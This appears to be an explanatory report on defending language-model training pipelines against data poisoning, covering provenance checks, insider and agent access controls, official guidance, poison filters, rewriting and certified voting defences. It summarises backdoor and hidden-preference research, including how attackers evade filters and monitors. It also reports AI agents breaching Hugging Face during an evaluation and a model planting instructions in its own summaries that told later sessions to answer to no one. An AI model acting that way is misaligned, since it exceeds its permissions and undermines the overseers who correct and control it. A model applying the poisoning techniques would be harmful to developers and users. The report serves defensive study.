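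| C | An attacker poisoned the text in February | 6be8 | 6be8 | Accepted |
| D | The owner corrected a spelling mistake in May | a815 | 20f9 | Rejected |

The check works for A and B. It misses the poison in C, because a matching hash shows only that the text is the same as on 1 March, when it was already poisoned. To catch C, somebody has to examine the text or test its effect on a model. The check also throws away D, a harmless page.

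A strict hash check can discard images that websites have only resized or re-encoded. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded well over half of the remaining images. A looser kind of hash tolerates small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

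Hashes also help only if people check them. Two older face datasets included hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to include hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

A signed manifest makes it harder for an intruder to replace both a file and its stored hash. The manifest lists every file in the dataset with its hash, and the person responsible signs it with a private cryptographic key. Before training starts, a program checks the signature and then the files. An attacker therefore needs the key or has to persuade its holder to sign a false list. Checking against the manifest also detects added or deleted files, which separate hashes can't do.

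Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to when Wikipedia's articles are copied. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't predict when to edit one. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism, so the researchers estimated that random order would protect 89.5% of articles, provided attackers did not keep reinserting their edits from new accounts. The second is to hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors had undone about half of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as many bad edits in the copy. Neither change helps with articles that few people watch, or with edits that look reasonable to a human reader.

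A developer can also restrict collection to an allow-list of approved sources. This keeps out pages from unknown sites but admits anything on an approved site, including a vandalised Wikipedia article or the new contents of an expired domain. Olmo 3's pipeline began with billions of documents, too many for anyone to vet their sources by hand. As a partial substitute, Carlini and colleagues mention trusting content only if it appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker who controls only one domain, but it would favour an operation like the Pravda network, which republishes the same claims on many sites of its own. A developer would also have to count the copies before removing duplicates, and work out which sites are independent.

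### Data from contractors and other suppliers

Post-training data comes from people and companies the developer pays, so the developer can test their work. Preference labels, where an annotator marks the better of two answers, are the easiest to test. A developer can mix in items whose correct answer it already knows and stop using annotators who get too many wrong. This catches people who click at random, but an annotator who reverses the labels on only one subject will probably pass. If the subject comes up in 1% of items and the developer checks 50 items chosen at random, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 concerns it. The developer can write extra items about sensitive subjects, but it has to guess which ones an attacker would choose.

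Another method is to give each item to several annotators and take the majority view. Suppose a tenth of the annotators work for an attacker and the developer assigns three at random to each item. The attacker's annotators will outvote the honest ones on 2.8% of items. If half the annotators work for the attacker, this rises to 50%. If all three always come from one compromised supplier, voting gives no protection. Using three annotators per item also triples the cost. Voting doesn't work for written examples, because no two people write the same answer, so the developer has to pay a second person to review each one.

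Per-annotator tracing means storing the identity of the annotator and the supplier with every example. It helps the developer identify what else to remove after finding one doctored example, but it doesn't prevent poisoning. The records can be misleading if annotators share or sell their accounts. If a contractor secretly used a chatbot to write the answers, the records identify only the contractor, even though any hidden preference came from the chatbot.

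Developers can also quarantine new batches of data, keeping them out of the main dataset until they have run statistical tests for poisoned data or trained a small trial model on the batch. However, a trial model with a backdoor will behave normally in ordinary tests, because the testers don't know which trigger to include.

Limiting each supplier's share of the data works against some attacks but not others. A 10% cap would keep a supplier far below the 40% share at which Draganov and colleagues planted a hidden preference, but it would hardly affect an attack with a trigger. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiments, 90 poisoned examples were enough for such an attack. That is less than 0.01% of a set as large as OLMo 2's 939,000 fine-tuning examples. If so few examples are still enough at that size, no workable cap would exclude the attacker.

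Reinforcement-learning environments, which combine the problems with the checker that scores them, need different treatment because they are software. Before using one, a developer can read the checker's code and run it on solutions known to be good or bad. It can also run the environment on a machine with no internet connection and record the environment's hash, so that the supplier can't change it later without the developer noticing. These tests can miss a checker that gives wrong scores only in rare situations, just as tests of a model can miss a backdoor.

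A downloaded model is the hardest component to inspect. A matching hash shows that the developer has the file the publisher released, but that file may contain a backdoor. Some older file formats can also run code on the developer's machine when someone opens the model. Even if the model isn't part of the final product, it is still a risk if it writes or filters training data. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, hidden preferences passed from one model to another through answers that looked harmless.

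### Stolen or altered?

Two companies that supply AI developers disclosed breaches in 2026. In both cases there is evidence that intruders gained access to data, but no public evidence that they altered any.

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials, and Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion group, then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Reports that the data included customers' datasets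 were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). By July, Mercor had lost Meta as a customer but was in talks to double its valuation, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026).

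The theft also creates a poisoning risk, because credentials that let an intruder read a database may also let them write to it. A customer that recorded hashes when its data arrived can check whether its own copy has changed since, but hashes of data that arrived after the intrusion can't show whether an intruder had already altered the files at Mercor. To rule that out, Mercor would have to compare its files with copies or hashes that predate the breach and that the intruder couldn't reach. Nolan's article mentions an outside forensic investigation but no such comparison. Stolen examples and instructions could also help someone write poisoned data that looks like a normal delivery.

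In July 2026, a system of AI agents breached Hugging Face, whose website hosts public models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses to run code on the company's servers when they processed it. The agents then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets.

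The company reported that its published software packages and container images (the bundles of software its servers run) were "verified clean". It said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. This second statement is weaker because it depends on how thoroughly the company looked and what records it had. A developer that had stored the hashes of the models it used before July could check those files itself. To check a model it first downloaded afterwards, it would need a hash from the model's publisher that had never depended on Hugging Face's systems.

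### Access inside the developer

Someone who works for the developer can bypass most of these checks by changing the dataset after it has passed them. The usual first safeguard is least privilege, which means giving people access only to what their job requires. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, the engineer who prepares academic PDFs would not have permission to edit the checker that scores mathematics problems.

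Developers' controls on access to their data filters matter for reading as well as editing. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined attack in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of several pretraining engineers. The officers use them to study the company's filters, without altering its dataset, and then publish poisoned code that the filters will miss. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough research note, suggests that companies might restrict knowledge of their filters and audits for this reason. But this secrecy would also prevent colleagues who can't see a filter from finding mistakes in it.

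Separation of duties divides a sensitive job between people. The engineer who builds a dataset shouldn't also control the stored hashes or be able to delete the log. Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single change. For example, when an engineer proposes a new filter setting, the system doesn't apply it until a second authorised person agrees. An insider then needs an accomplice, a stolen account or a colleague who approves without checking the change. The rule doesn't bind an executive who can order both people to approve or who has an emergency account that skips the step.

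Approvers also have trouble seeing what they are approving. A one-line change to a filter setting may admit a million more documents. The proposer can attach a random sample, but if 250 of the million are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of containing even one, and the approver would still have to recognise it. Two-person approval is therefore better at stopping unexplained changes than at finding poisoned documents in a change that has a good reason.

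Reproducible data builds help detect tampering that leaves the code untouched. The developer records the exact inputs, software versions and random seeds so that a second team can rerun the pipeline and compare hashes. If somebody has added documents to the output, the hashes will differ. Rebuilding a whole pretraining dataset is expensive, but a developer can rebuild part of it. If the second team rebuilds 50 randomly chosen files out of 1,000, it has a 5% chance of catching an insider who put all the poison in one file. If the insider spread 250 documents over 250 files, the team is almost certain to find at least one. The pipeline must give identical results each time, which is hard to achieve when a language model writes or scores some of the data. The method also misses any poison in the original inputs, because the rebuild reproduces it.

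A developer can isolate the training machines by disconnecting them from the internet and admitting data only through a single gateway that checks the signed manifest. This stops a last-minute download or a connection from an engineer's laptop. It doesn't stop poisoned data in an approved dataset, and the staff who run the gateway become obvious targets for bribery or blackmail.

Insider-threat programmes usually combine background checks with monitoring for unusual behaviour, such as an engineer opening datasets unrelated to their work. Monitoring works poorly against someone whose normal job includes the harmful action. For example, a data engineer who adds documents every day won't stand out by adding 250 more.

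Companies have disclosed little about which of these measures they use for training data. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, mainly to prevent theft. It said the measures included two-party approval for access to the model's weights, but a rule about reading or copying weights doesn't necessarily cover someone who edits a fine-tuning dataset. Banerjee and Aarne find this imbalance across the industry. They write that the research organisation RAND has published a framework for keeping weights secret, but that nobody has produced an equivalent for integrity.

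Forethought's note sets out three measures against poisoning by insiders or hackers. Companies would prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audit every trained model, and keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. The author suspects that leading companies currently do only the audits and don't reliably prevent swaps. This is an informed guess, since the note offers no evidence for it and the companies publish few details. The author also argues that swapping the model may be the easiest attack, because it requires no poisoned data.

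Outsiders can't determine how well developers control what enters training and who can change it. Because the Allen Institute publishes its data and code, another team could in principle rebuild parts of Olmo 3's dataset and look for differences. Customers of a closed model have only the developer's word that two people approved a change or that the dataset matched its manifest. Publishing a hash of a private dataset would stop the company from later presenting a different dataset as the original, but by itself would prove little else. Banerjee and Aarne want US intelligence agencies to test companies' defences by attacking them. This would provide better evidence than a written policy, although an attack might fail only because the testers ran out of time.

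### AI agents that work on the pipeline

AI models now write much of the code that these controls protect. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. In one session, an agent with an engineer's permissions can edit a filter, generate training examples and change the test that evaluates them.

Developers can apply the same principles to agents as to staff. Each agent should have its own identity. If it works through an engineer's account, reviewers can't tell from the log which of them made a change. The agent should be able to write only to a separate working copy, with no access to the approved dataset, the stored hashes or the rules that decide who must approve changes. A person then reviews its proposed changes before they take effect. The Hugging Face intrusion shows why an agent's credentials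 should be narrow and expire quickly, since the attacking agents used credentials they found during the intrusion.

OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its models had exploited Hugging Face in an incident that arose from a security evaluation. One of the models was an internal research prototype, which the company has since deactivated, encrypted and made unavailable to its researchers. Agents under evaluation therefore need restrictions as tight as those on agents that write pipeline code, particularly if both can reach the same credentials.

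Human approval becomes less reliable as AI writes more code. An engineer who supervises several agents may receive more changes than anyone can read carefully, and will be tempted to have another model review them. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, both may have the same backdoor. Forethought describes a worse possibility, in which an attacker's secret password also works on the monitoring models and stops them from reporting the attack. A reviewer model from a different developer would reduce this risk, unless both developers trained on the same poisoned pages.

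Agents can also change what a model does without touching any code. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. In one, Outlook India reports, an unreleased model had inserted instructions into summaries of its own work. When a system runs out of room during a long task, it uses such summaries to continue in a fresh session. OpenAI found 27 summaries with unauthorised instructions. In one, the model wrote that the reader was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and did not need to answer to companies or governments.

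The instructions could affect the later session that received the summary, much as a prompt injection would. They did not change the model's weights, but they could if a developer used the summaries as training examples, which the article doesn't say happened. OpenAI described the behaviour as extremely rare and warned against using its examples to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. A sensible precaution is to treat anything an agent writes for later use as untrusted data and quarantine it like a contractor's delivery.

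Text that agents publish on other sites could return to training data through web crawls. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A crawler could pick up an agent's writing from a neglected public site like this before anyone deleted it. A developer that keeps a log of its agents' posts could exclude those pages from its next crawl, but other developers would not have that log.

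### What governments recommend

Official guidance supports most of the controls on data but covers the people and agents who handle it in less detail. The fullest text is *AI Data Security*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wrote with the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and partners in Britain and New Zealand. The NSA (2025) released it on 22 May 2025. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, so some of the advice suits a company that trains large models from scratch poorly.

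The agencies adopt Carlini and colleagues' defences almost unchanged, including hashes for raw data and randomised or delayed snapshots. They also want whoever revises a dataset to sign the new version, and they want changes recorded in a ledger that people can add to but not delete from. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and look for changes. This is stricter than keeping a log for later, because the check happens before poisoned data can affect the model.

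The agencies recommend asking suppliers for a formal certificate that the data is free of "known compromised data". A supplier could truthfully sign this while delivering poisoned examples that nobody has discovered. The certificate may help a customer hold the supplier responsible afterwards, but it doesn't replace testing the data.

The agencies also recommend adding clean training data so that it outnumbers the poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest that this does little against a backdoor, though it could still dilute a general preference of the kind Draganov and colleagues planted.

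The agencies also tell operators to suspect an attack if a system's performance changes abruptly, and natural drift in its inputs if it changes gradually. But a faulty update may also cause an abrupt change, as Anthropic's customers found, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until somebody uses the trigger.

The guidance doesn't require two people to approve a change, and it doesn't discuss AI agents that write pipeline code or training data. For general security practice, it refers readers to NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of controls for all kinds of information systems. The catalogue includes separation of duties, least privilege and dual authorisation, but developers have to work out for themselves which changes to a training pipeline are serious enough to need a second person's approval.

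ETSI, a European standards body, recommends in its 2025 baseline requirements for AI security (TS 104 223) that developers record the web address and collection time of public data, so that a developer who hears about a poisoned page can check whether it is in the dataset. Another joint information sheet from the NSA covers the wider supply chain, including models, software, hardware and outside services, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*.

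The May 2025 guidance describes filtering malicious material out of web-crawled data as a "best-effort endeavor" for which the agencies can't yet prescribe precise methods. A crawled page also has no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to examine such data not to use it for now. Developers of large language models can hardly follow that advice, since most of their pretraining text comes from the web.

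## Can poison be found in the data or made harmless during training?

A developer who can't keep poisoned pages out of a crawl can try to remove them before training, or train in a way that limits their effect. Filters work well against poison that contains something unusual, such as a rare string or an openly harmful answer, but they have done badly against poison that looks like ordinary data. An attacker can now produce that kind easily with a language model.

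### Filters that read the text

The simplest filters apply fixed rules, like those the Olmo team used to remove spam and repetitive pages. Such filters might well remove the gibberish documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment, but would probably keep the ordinary prose that Hu and colleagues used to plant a malicious command.

A word-frequency filter compares a new dataset with one of similar size that the developer trusts. It divides each word's count in the new dataset by its count in the trusted one, and flags examples that contain words with very high ratios. Suppose the made-up word "BadMagick" occurs 400 times in the new dataset and never in the trusted one. The filter treats the count of zero as one, to avoid dividing by zero, so the ratio is 400. This works for a fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand examples, but a web crawl contains millions of rare usernames, part numbers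 and misspellings, and a trigger that occurs 250 times won't stand out among them.

Deduplication removes repeated documents by hashing every document and keeping one copy of any whose hashes match. To find near-copies, it splits documents into short overlapping runs of words and measures how many they share. If an attacker posts the same page at 250 addresses, deduplication keeps only one copy, but it keeps all 250 if the texts are different.

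Poisoned examples can be varied with little effort. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write them for *PoisonForge*, used a second model to score how natural they looked, and kept the best of up to three attempts. The examples contained no trigger and taught models to work a chosen year, animal, place or name into their poems. After training on ten of these and 1,000 ordinary examples, 11 of the 12 models did so in more than 70% of tests, at the settings that worked best for each model. On unrelated tasks the chosen item appeared in about 0.5% of answers, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

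A language model can catch harmful text that contains no odd words. The developer can ask the model whether each example looks suspicious, or have it list suspicious themes from a sample and then remove every example that matches one. Running a model over a text takes roughly a third of the computing needed to train a model of the same size on it, so reviewing a whole crawl is practical only with a model much smaller than the one being trained. A model that sees one document at a time also can't detect patterns across documents, such as an odd phrase preceding an odd reply, which would be suspicious on 250 pages but not on one.

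### Filters that use a model's internal representations

A model converts each text or image it processes into long lists of numbers called representations. Inputs that the model treats alike have similar representations. Two methods from 2018, both designed for classifiers (models that choose from a fixed list of labels), look for poison in these numbers.

Chen and colleagues proposed activation clustering. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, records the model's representation of every example, and splits the examples under each label into two groups by similarity. If an attacker has added pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker and labelled them "speed limit", the model has learned to give that label for two different reasons, so the stickered signs tend to form a separate small group. The developer then inspects or deletes that group.

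Tran and colleagues proposed spectral signatures, which give each example a score. The developer computes the average representation *r̄* and subtracts it from every example's representation *r*, which is called centring. The next step is to find the top singular direction *v*, the direction of length one along which the centred representations vary most. The score is the squared projection onto that direction:

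score = ((*r* − *r̄*) · *v*)²

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores. Suppose each representation has only two numbers. Four clean examples lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a poisoned one lies at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0) and the main direction is horizontal. The clean examples score 1, 9, 4 and 4, and the poisoned one scores 64. If the poisoned example had been at (0.5, 0), close to the others, it would have scored 0.16, and the filter would have removed a clean example instead.

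Poison stands out if it is different enough, and common enough, to determine the data's main direction of variation. Let *ε* be the poisoned share of the data, *d* the distance between the average poisoned and average clean representation, and *σ* the largest standard deviation of the clean data in any direction. The gap between the two averages adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*² to the variance along the line that joins them, and the poison stands out if this exceeds *σ*². The gap must therefore be more than 2 standard deviations if half of the data is poisoned, and more than about 10 if 1% is. For 250 documents among 100 million it must be more than 630, which is far too large for poisoned text that resembles the clean text.

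Poison is easier to find in a classifier's training data because the developer can examine the examples one label at a time, and poison makes up a larger share of the examples with a single label than of the whole dataset. Text for training a language model has no such labels.

### 250 poisoned documents among 100 million

Because poison is rare, even a very accurate filter can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose a filter catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If a developer runs it on 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, it will catch about 238 poisoned documents and wrongly flag about 1 million clean ones.

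| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | about 238 | about 12 |
| Clean documents | about 1 million | about 99 million |

Human review of the flagged documents is not feasible. Only one in about 4,200 of them is poisoned, and a person who spent a minute on each would need about eight years of full-time work to check them all. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poison on sight.

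Automatic removal may still be worthwhile. If the developer deletes everything the filter flags, 1% of the clean text is lost and about 12 poisoned documents remain, fewer than the 100 with which Souly and colleagues' attack failed. Losing 1% of a web crawl usually does little harm, but the loss may fall heavily on one kind of text. For example, a filter that reacts to the formatting of computer code could remove much of the programming data.

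The 95% catch rate is the least reliable figure in this calculation, because a developer can measure it only on poison it already has, and an attacker can adapt to the filter. The attacker could publish 5,000 poisoned documents so that 250 remain after filtering, or test drafts against a similar filter and publish only those that pass. If the poison ends up looking no more suspicious than ordinary text, the filter will flag it at about the same 1% rate, catching two or three of 250 poisoned documents. A second filter helps only if it catches what the first one misses, and an attacker can test drafts against both.

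### Hidden preferences in ordinary answers

Draganov and colleagues tested filters under conditions that favoured the defender, but the filters still detected very little of the poison. Their attack, first published in February 2026, builds on an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning. In the original demonstration, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists began to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights.

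Draganov and colleagues replaced the numbers with short answers to everyday instructions, and the preference then passed between unrelated models. They tested preferences for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The dataset favouring the United Kingdom included "59°" as the answer to a temperature conversion and "A software intermediary" as an explanation of an API. The instructions came from a public set of 52,000, and the teachers were Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The main student models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B, and they later added versions of Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.

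To measure success, the researchers gave each student about 50 versions of the prompt "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean data almost never named it. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 Mini, with Gemma 3 as the teacher, after each of the 11 defences, one of which was a control that removed a tenth of the examples at random.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
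|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, general reference data | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, clean version of the same data as reference | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, not told about the attack | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, told the target and method | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
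| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest, which looks for outliers | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

None of the word-frequency filters or judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The basic word-frequency filter flagged between 4.1% and 5.1% of them, compared with 3.6% of clean data, so it barely distinguished the two. Both kinds of filter caught every example of a standard backdoor with the trigger "BadMagick", so the filters themselves worked. The informed judge found a few traces in the British dataset, such as "bin liners" in a list of things people forget for a party, but most examples contained none.

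Paraphrasing lowered the average across the four targets from 60% to 33% in GPT-4.1 Mini, and from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues undersell it when they call its reductions, like those from the informed judge, marginal. The apparent rise for the United Kingdom is about eight answers and could be chance. The last defence in the table was unrealistically generous because it used a classifier trained on the same poison it had to find. The classifier identified the right dataset only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. Removing what it flagged eliminated the preference for Stalin but not the other three.

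The main limit of these tests is that most of the datasets were wholly poisoned, so any examples left after filtering were still poison. Draganov and colleagues found that the attack's strength depends on the poisoned share, which filtering could not reduce here. The tests were especially unsuitable for activation clustering and spectral signatures, which look for a minority that differs from the rest, because centring subtracts anything that all the examples have in common. The team also took the representations from a general-purpose text model, whereas the original methods use a model trained on the suspect data, in which the poison may have left a stronger mark. The table is therefore weak evidence of how either method would perform on a mixed dataset.

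The judges' low detection rates are better evidence, because there is no reason to expect a judge that can't recognise a poisoned answer in a wholly poisoned dataset to recognise it among clean ones. The team also tested the version of its attack that uses a trigger, with only half of the dataset poisoned. Hints of Reagan in the prompt made the model favour Catholicism, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed this backdoor.

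All the answers were short, and the planted behaviour was only naming a particular favourite, so the results may not apply to long answers or to skills such as writing insecure code. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning. They recommend that developers also audit the model after training.

### Poison that looks harmless on its own

A developer who knows what a poisoned model does wrong may not find the poison by searching the training data for that behaviour. If an agent runs a strange command, for example, the documents that taught it to do so may not contain the command. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared anywhere in the training data. They used an optimisation method to craft other texts that taught the pair indirectly. These texts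 made up less than 0.005% of the pretraining tokens, and the models learned the pair without losing performance on standard benchmarks.

The team intended the technique for dataset owners, who could plant such a secret and later test whether a company had trained on their data without permission. But an attacker could use the same technique, and an investigator who searched for the secret would find nothing and might wrongly clear the dataset. The crafted texts might still be detectable in other ways, for instance if their wording is unnatural. An outsider might also struggle to plant enough of them, since 0.005% of Olmo 3's pretraining data is 275 million tokens.

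Testing a suspect batch by training a small model on it can also fail because some poison has no effect until the developer adds clean data, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found. The researchers told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the new copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

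Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing numbers always occurs together with the name Michael, so training can attribute the tendency towards German to either one. It mostly attributes the tendency to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the tendency, which leaves only the name to account for it. The researchers express this as a formula for *L*, the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

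*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the name, respectively. The paper uses illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*. With those values and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The formula is a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works without clean data.

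The German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, so the type of clean data matters. The effect also requires a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on hidden preferences without a trigger, in which making a quarter of the data clean nearly stopped the transfer. This fits Draganov and colleagues' finding that a larger clean share weakens their attack. The language-model experiments fine-tuned two small models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

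A developer who quarantines a contractor's delivery should therefore train the trial model on the delivery mixed with similar clean data. The developer should then test the model with whatever distinguishes the delivery from the rest of the data, such as a name or template found only there. Adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poison, as the security agencies advise, could in some circumstances make a backdoor stronger.

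### Rewriting every example

A developer who can't tell which examples are poisoned can have a language model rewrite all of them. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) report much better results with this approach than Draganov and colleagues did. For each training example, their program finds the three most similar examples in a collection of harmless text. It gives these to a rewriting model as samples of safe phrasing, along with an instruction to remove any malicious content. The developer then fine-tunes on the rewritten dataset.

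Halloran and Bhatt tested five backdoor attacks on four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The attacks trained the models to comply with harmful requests when triggered by words or phrases such as "Current year: 2024". Each training set had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. The table shows the share of triggered harmful requests that the models did not refuse, averaged over the attacks and models.

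| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless samples | 30.7% |
| Rewriting with the same safety instruction but no samples | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model answers | 49.0% |
| Crow, which changes the training procedure | 68.6% |

In a timed test on the largest model, the rewriting defence lengthened the run, including training and testing, by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. CleanGen made the run seven times as long. Rewriting the 800 examples took just over a minute. At that rate, a single graphics processor could rewrite OLMo 2's 939,000 fine-tuning examples in about 22 hours, though longer examples would take more time. In a separate test on an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, rewriting did not lower the models' average benchmark scores.

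Another experiment used poison without a trigger, in which 2% of 5,000 examples taught models to comply with harmful requests in general. On a standard safety test where a higher score means more harmful help, poisoning raised the score of the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 2.1% to 72.0%. The score was 33.4% with the rewriting defence and 73.3% with plain paraphrasing, which didn't help.

These results conflict less with Draganov and colleagues' than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Plain paraphrasing lowered the average attack success rate by about 45% in both Halloran and Bhatt's backdoor tests and Draganov and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1 Mini. One team counts a partial reduction as a successful defence, while the other sees the remaining effect as a successful attack. For a developer, an attack success rate of 30.7% is better than 74.6%, but the model is still dangerous.

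The larger difference is that Halloran and Bhatt's poisoned examples contained openly harmful content, which the rewriting model could recognise and remove, whereas an answer such as "59°" contains none. Nobody appears to have tried the full rewriting method on Draganov and colleagues' datasets, but it would do little more there than ordinary paraphrasing. Halloran and Bhatt prove that adding harmless samples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but their proof assumes that such samples shift the rewriting model towards harmless text and doesn't quantify the shift.

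They also didn't test an attacker who expects the data to be rewritten. A good rewrite keeps the meaning, so a topic used as a trigger can survive it, as the Reagan trigger did. The rewriting model could also spread any hidden preference of its own to every example.

Changing the training procedure avoids this risk. Crow penalises a model when its layers respond inconsistently to small disturbances, but it hardly reduced the attacks in Halloran and Bhatt's tests. Sun and colleagues tried a simpler measure. Fine-tuning often corrects the model only on the answers, and their attack became substantially less successful when they also corrected it on the instructions. An attacker could perhaps compensate with more or better examples, so this precaution is easy to take but may not be dependable.

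### Training separate models and counting votes

Certified defences limit how much any one example can affect the result and calculate how many poisoned examples the system can tolerate, whatever those examples contain. They don't try to recognise poison. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed such a defence for classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

The method divides the training data into, say, 1,000 separate parts. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding one example doesn't move any of the others. The developer trains one model on each part, and the 1,000 models vote on every new input. An inserted example enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote per input.

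Suppose 620 models label a picture "cat" and 380 label it "dog". In the worst case, each inserted example turns one vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog" and reduces the lead of 240 by two. After 119 insertions the vote is 501 to 499, and "cat" still wins. One more produces a tie, so the system tolerates 120 insertions if ties go to "cat" and 119 if they go to "dog". In general, with *n*₁ votes for the winner and *n*₂ for the runner-up, the number is

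(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down,

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

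On a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, they could do so against nine. Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so on harder tasks the models make more mistakes and the votes are closer.

This is a serious problem for large language models. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens among 1,000 models would give each model 5.5 billion tokens, fewer than the smallest dataset in the 250-document experiment contained. The models would be far weaker than Olmo 3, and the developer would have to run all 1,000 to produce each word of an answer.

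Text generation also weakens the guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that each token depends on the ones before it. A guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same, so an attacker who changes the first token invalidates it. There are also a huge number of possible answers, many of them equally good. If poison makes a model begin with "To" instead of "You", the answer has changed but may be no worse.

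Ghitu and Wicker therefore calculate how many changes an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models vote on an agent's next action, with 60 for "read", 40 for "list" and none for "delete". An attacker can make "list" win by changing 11 votes, which may not matter, but has to change 34 to make "delete" win outright. The stronger guarantee applies only to outputs the developer has specified as harmful in advance.

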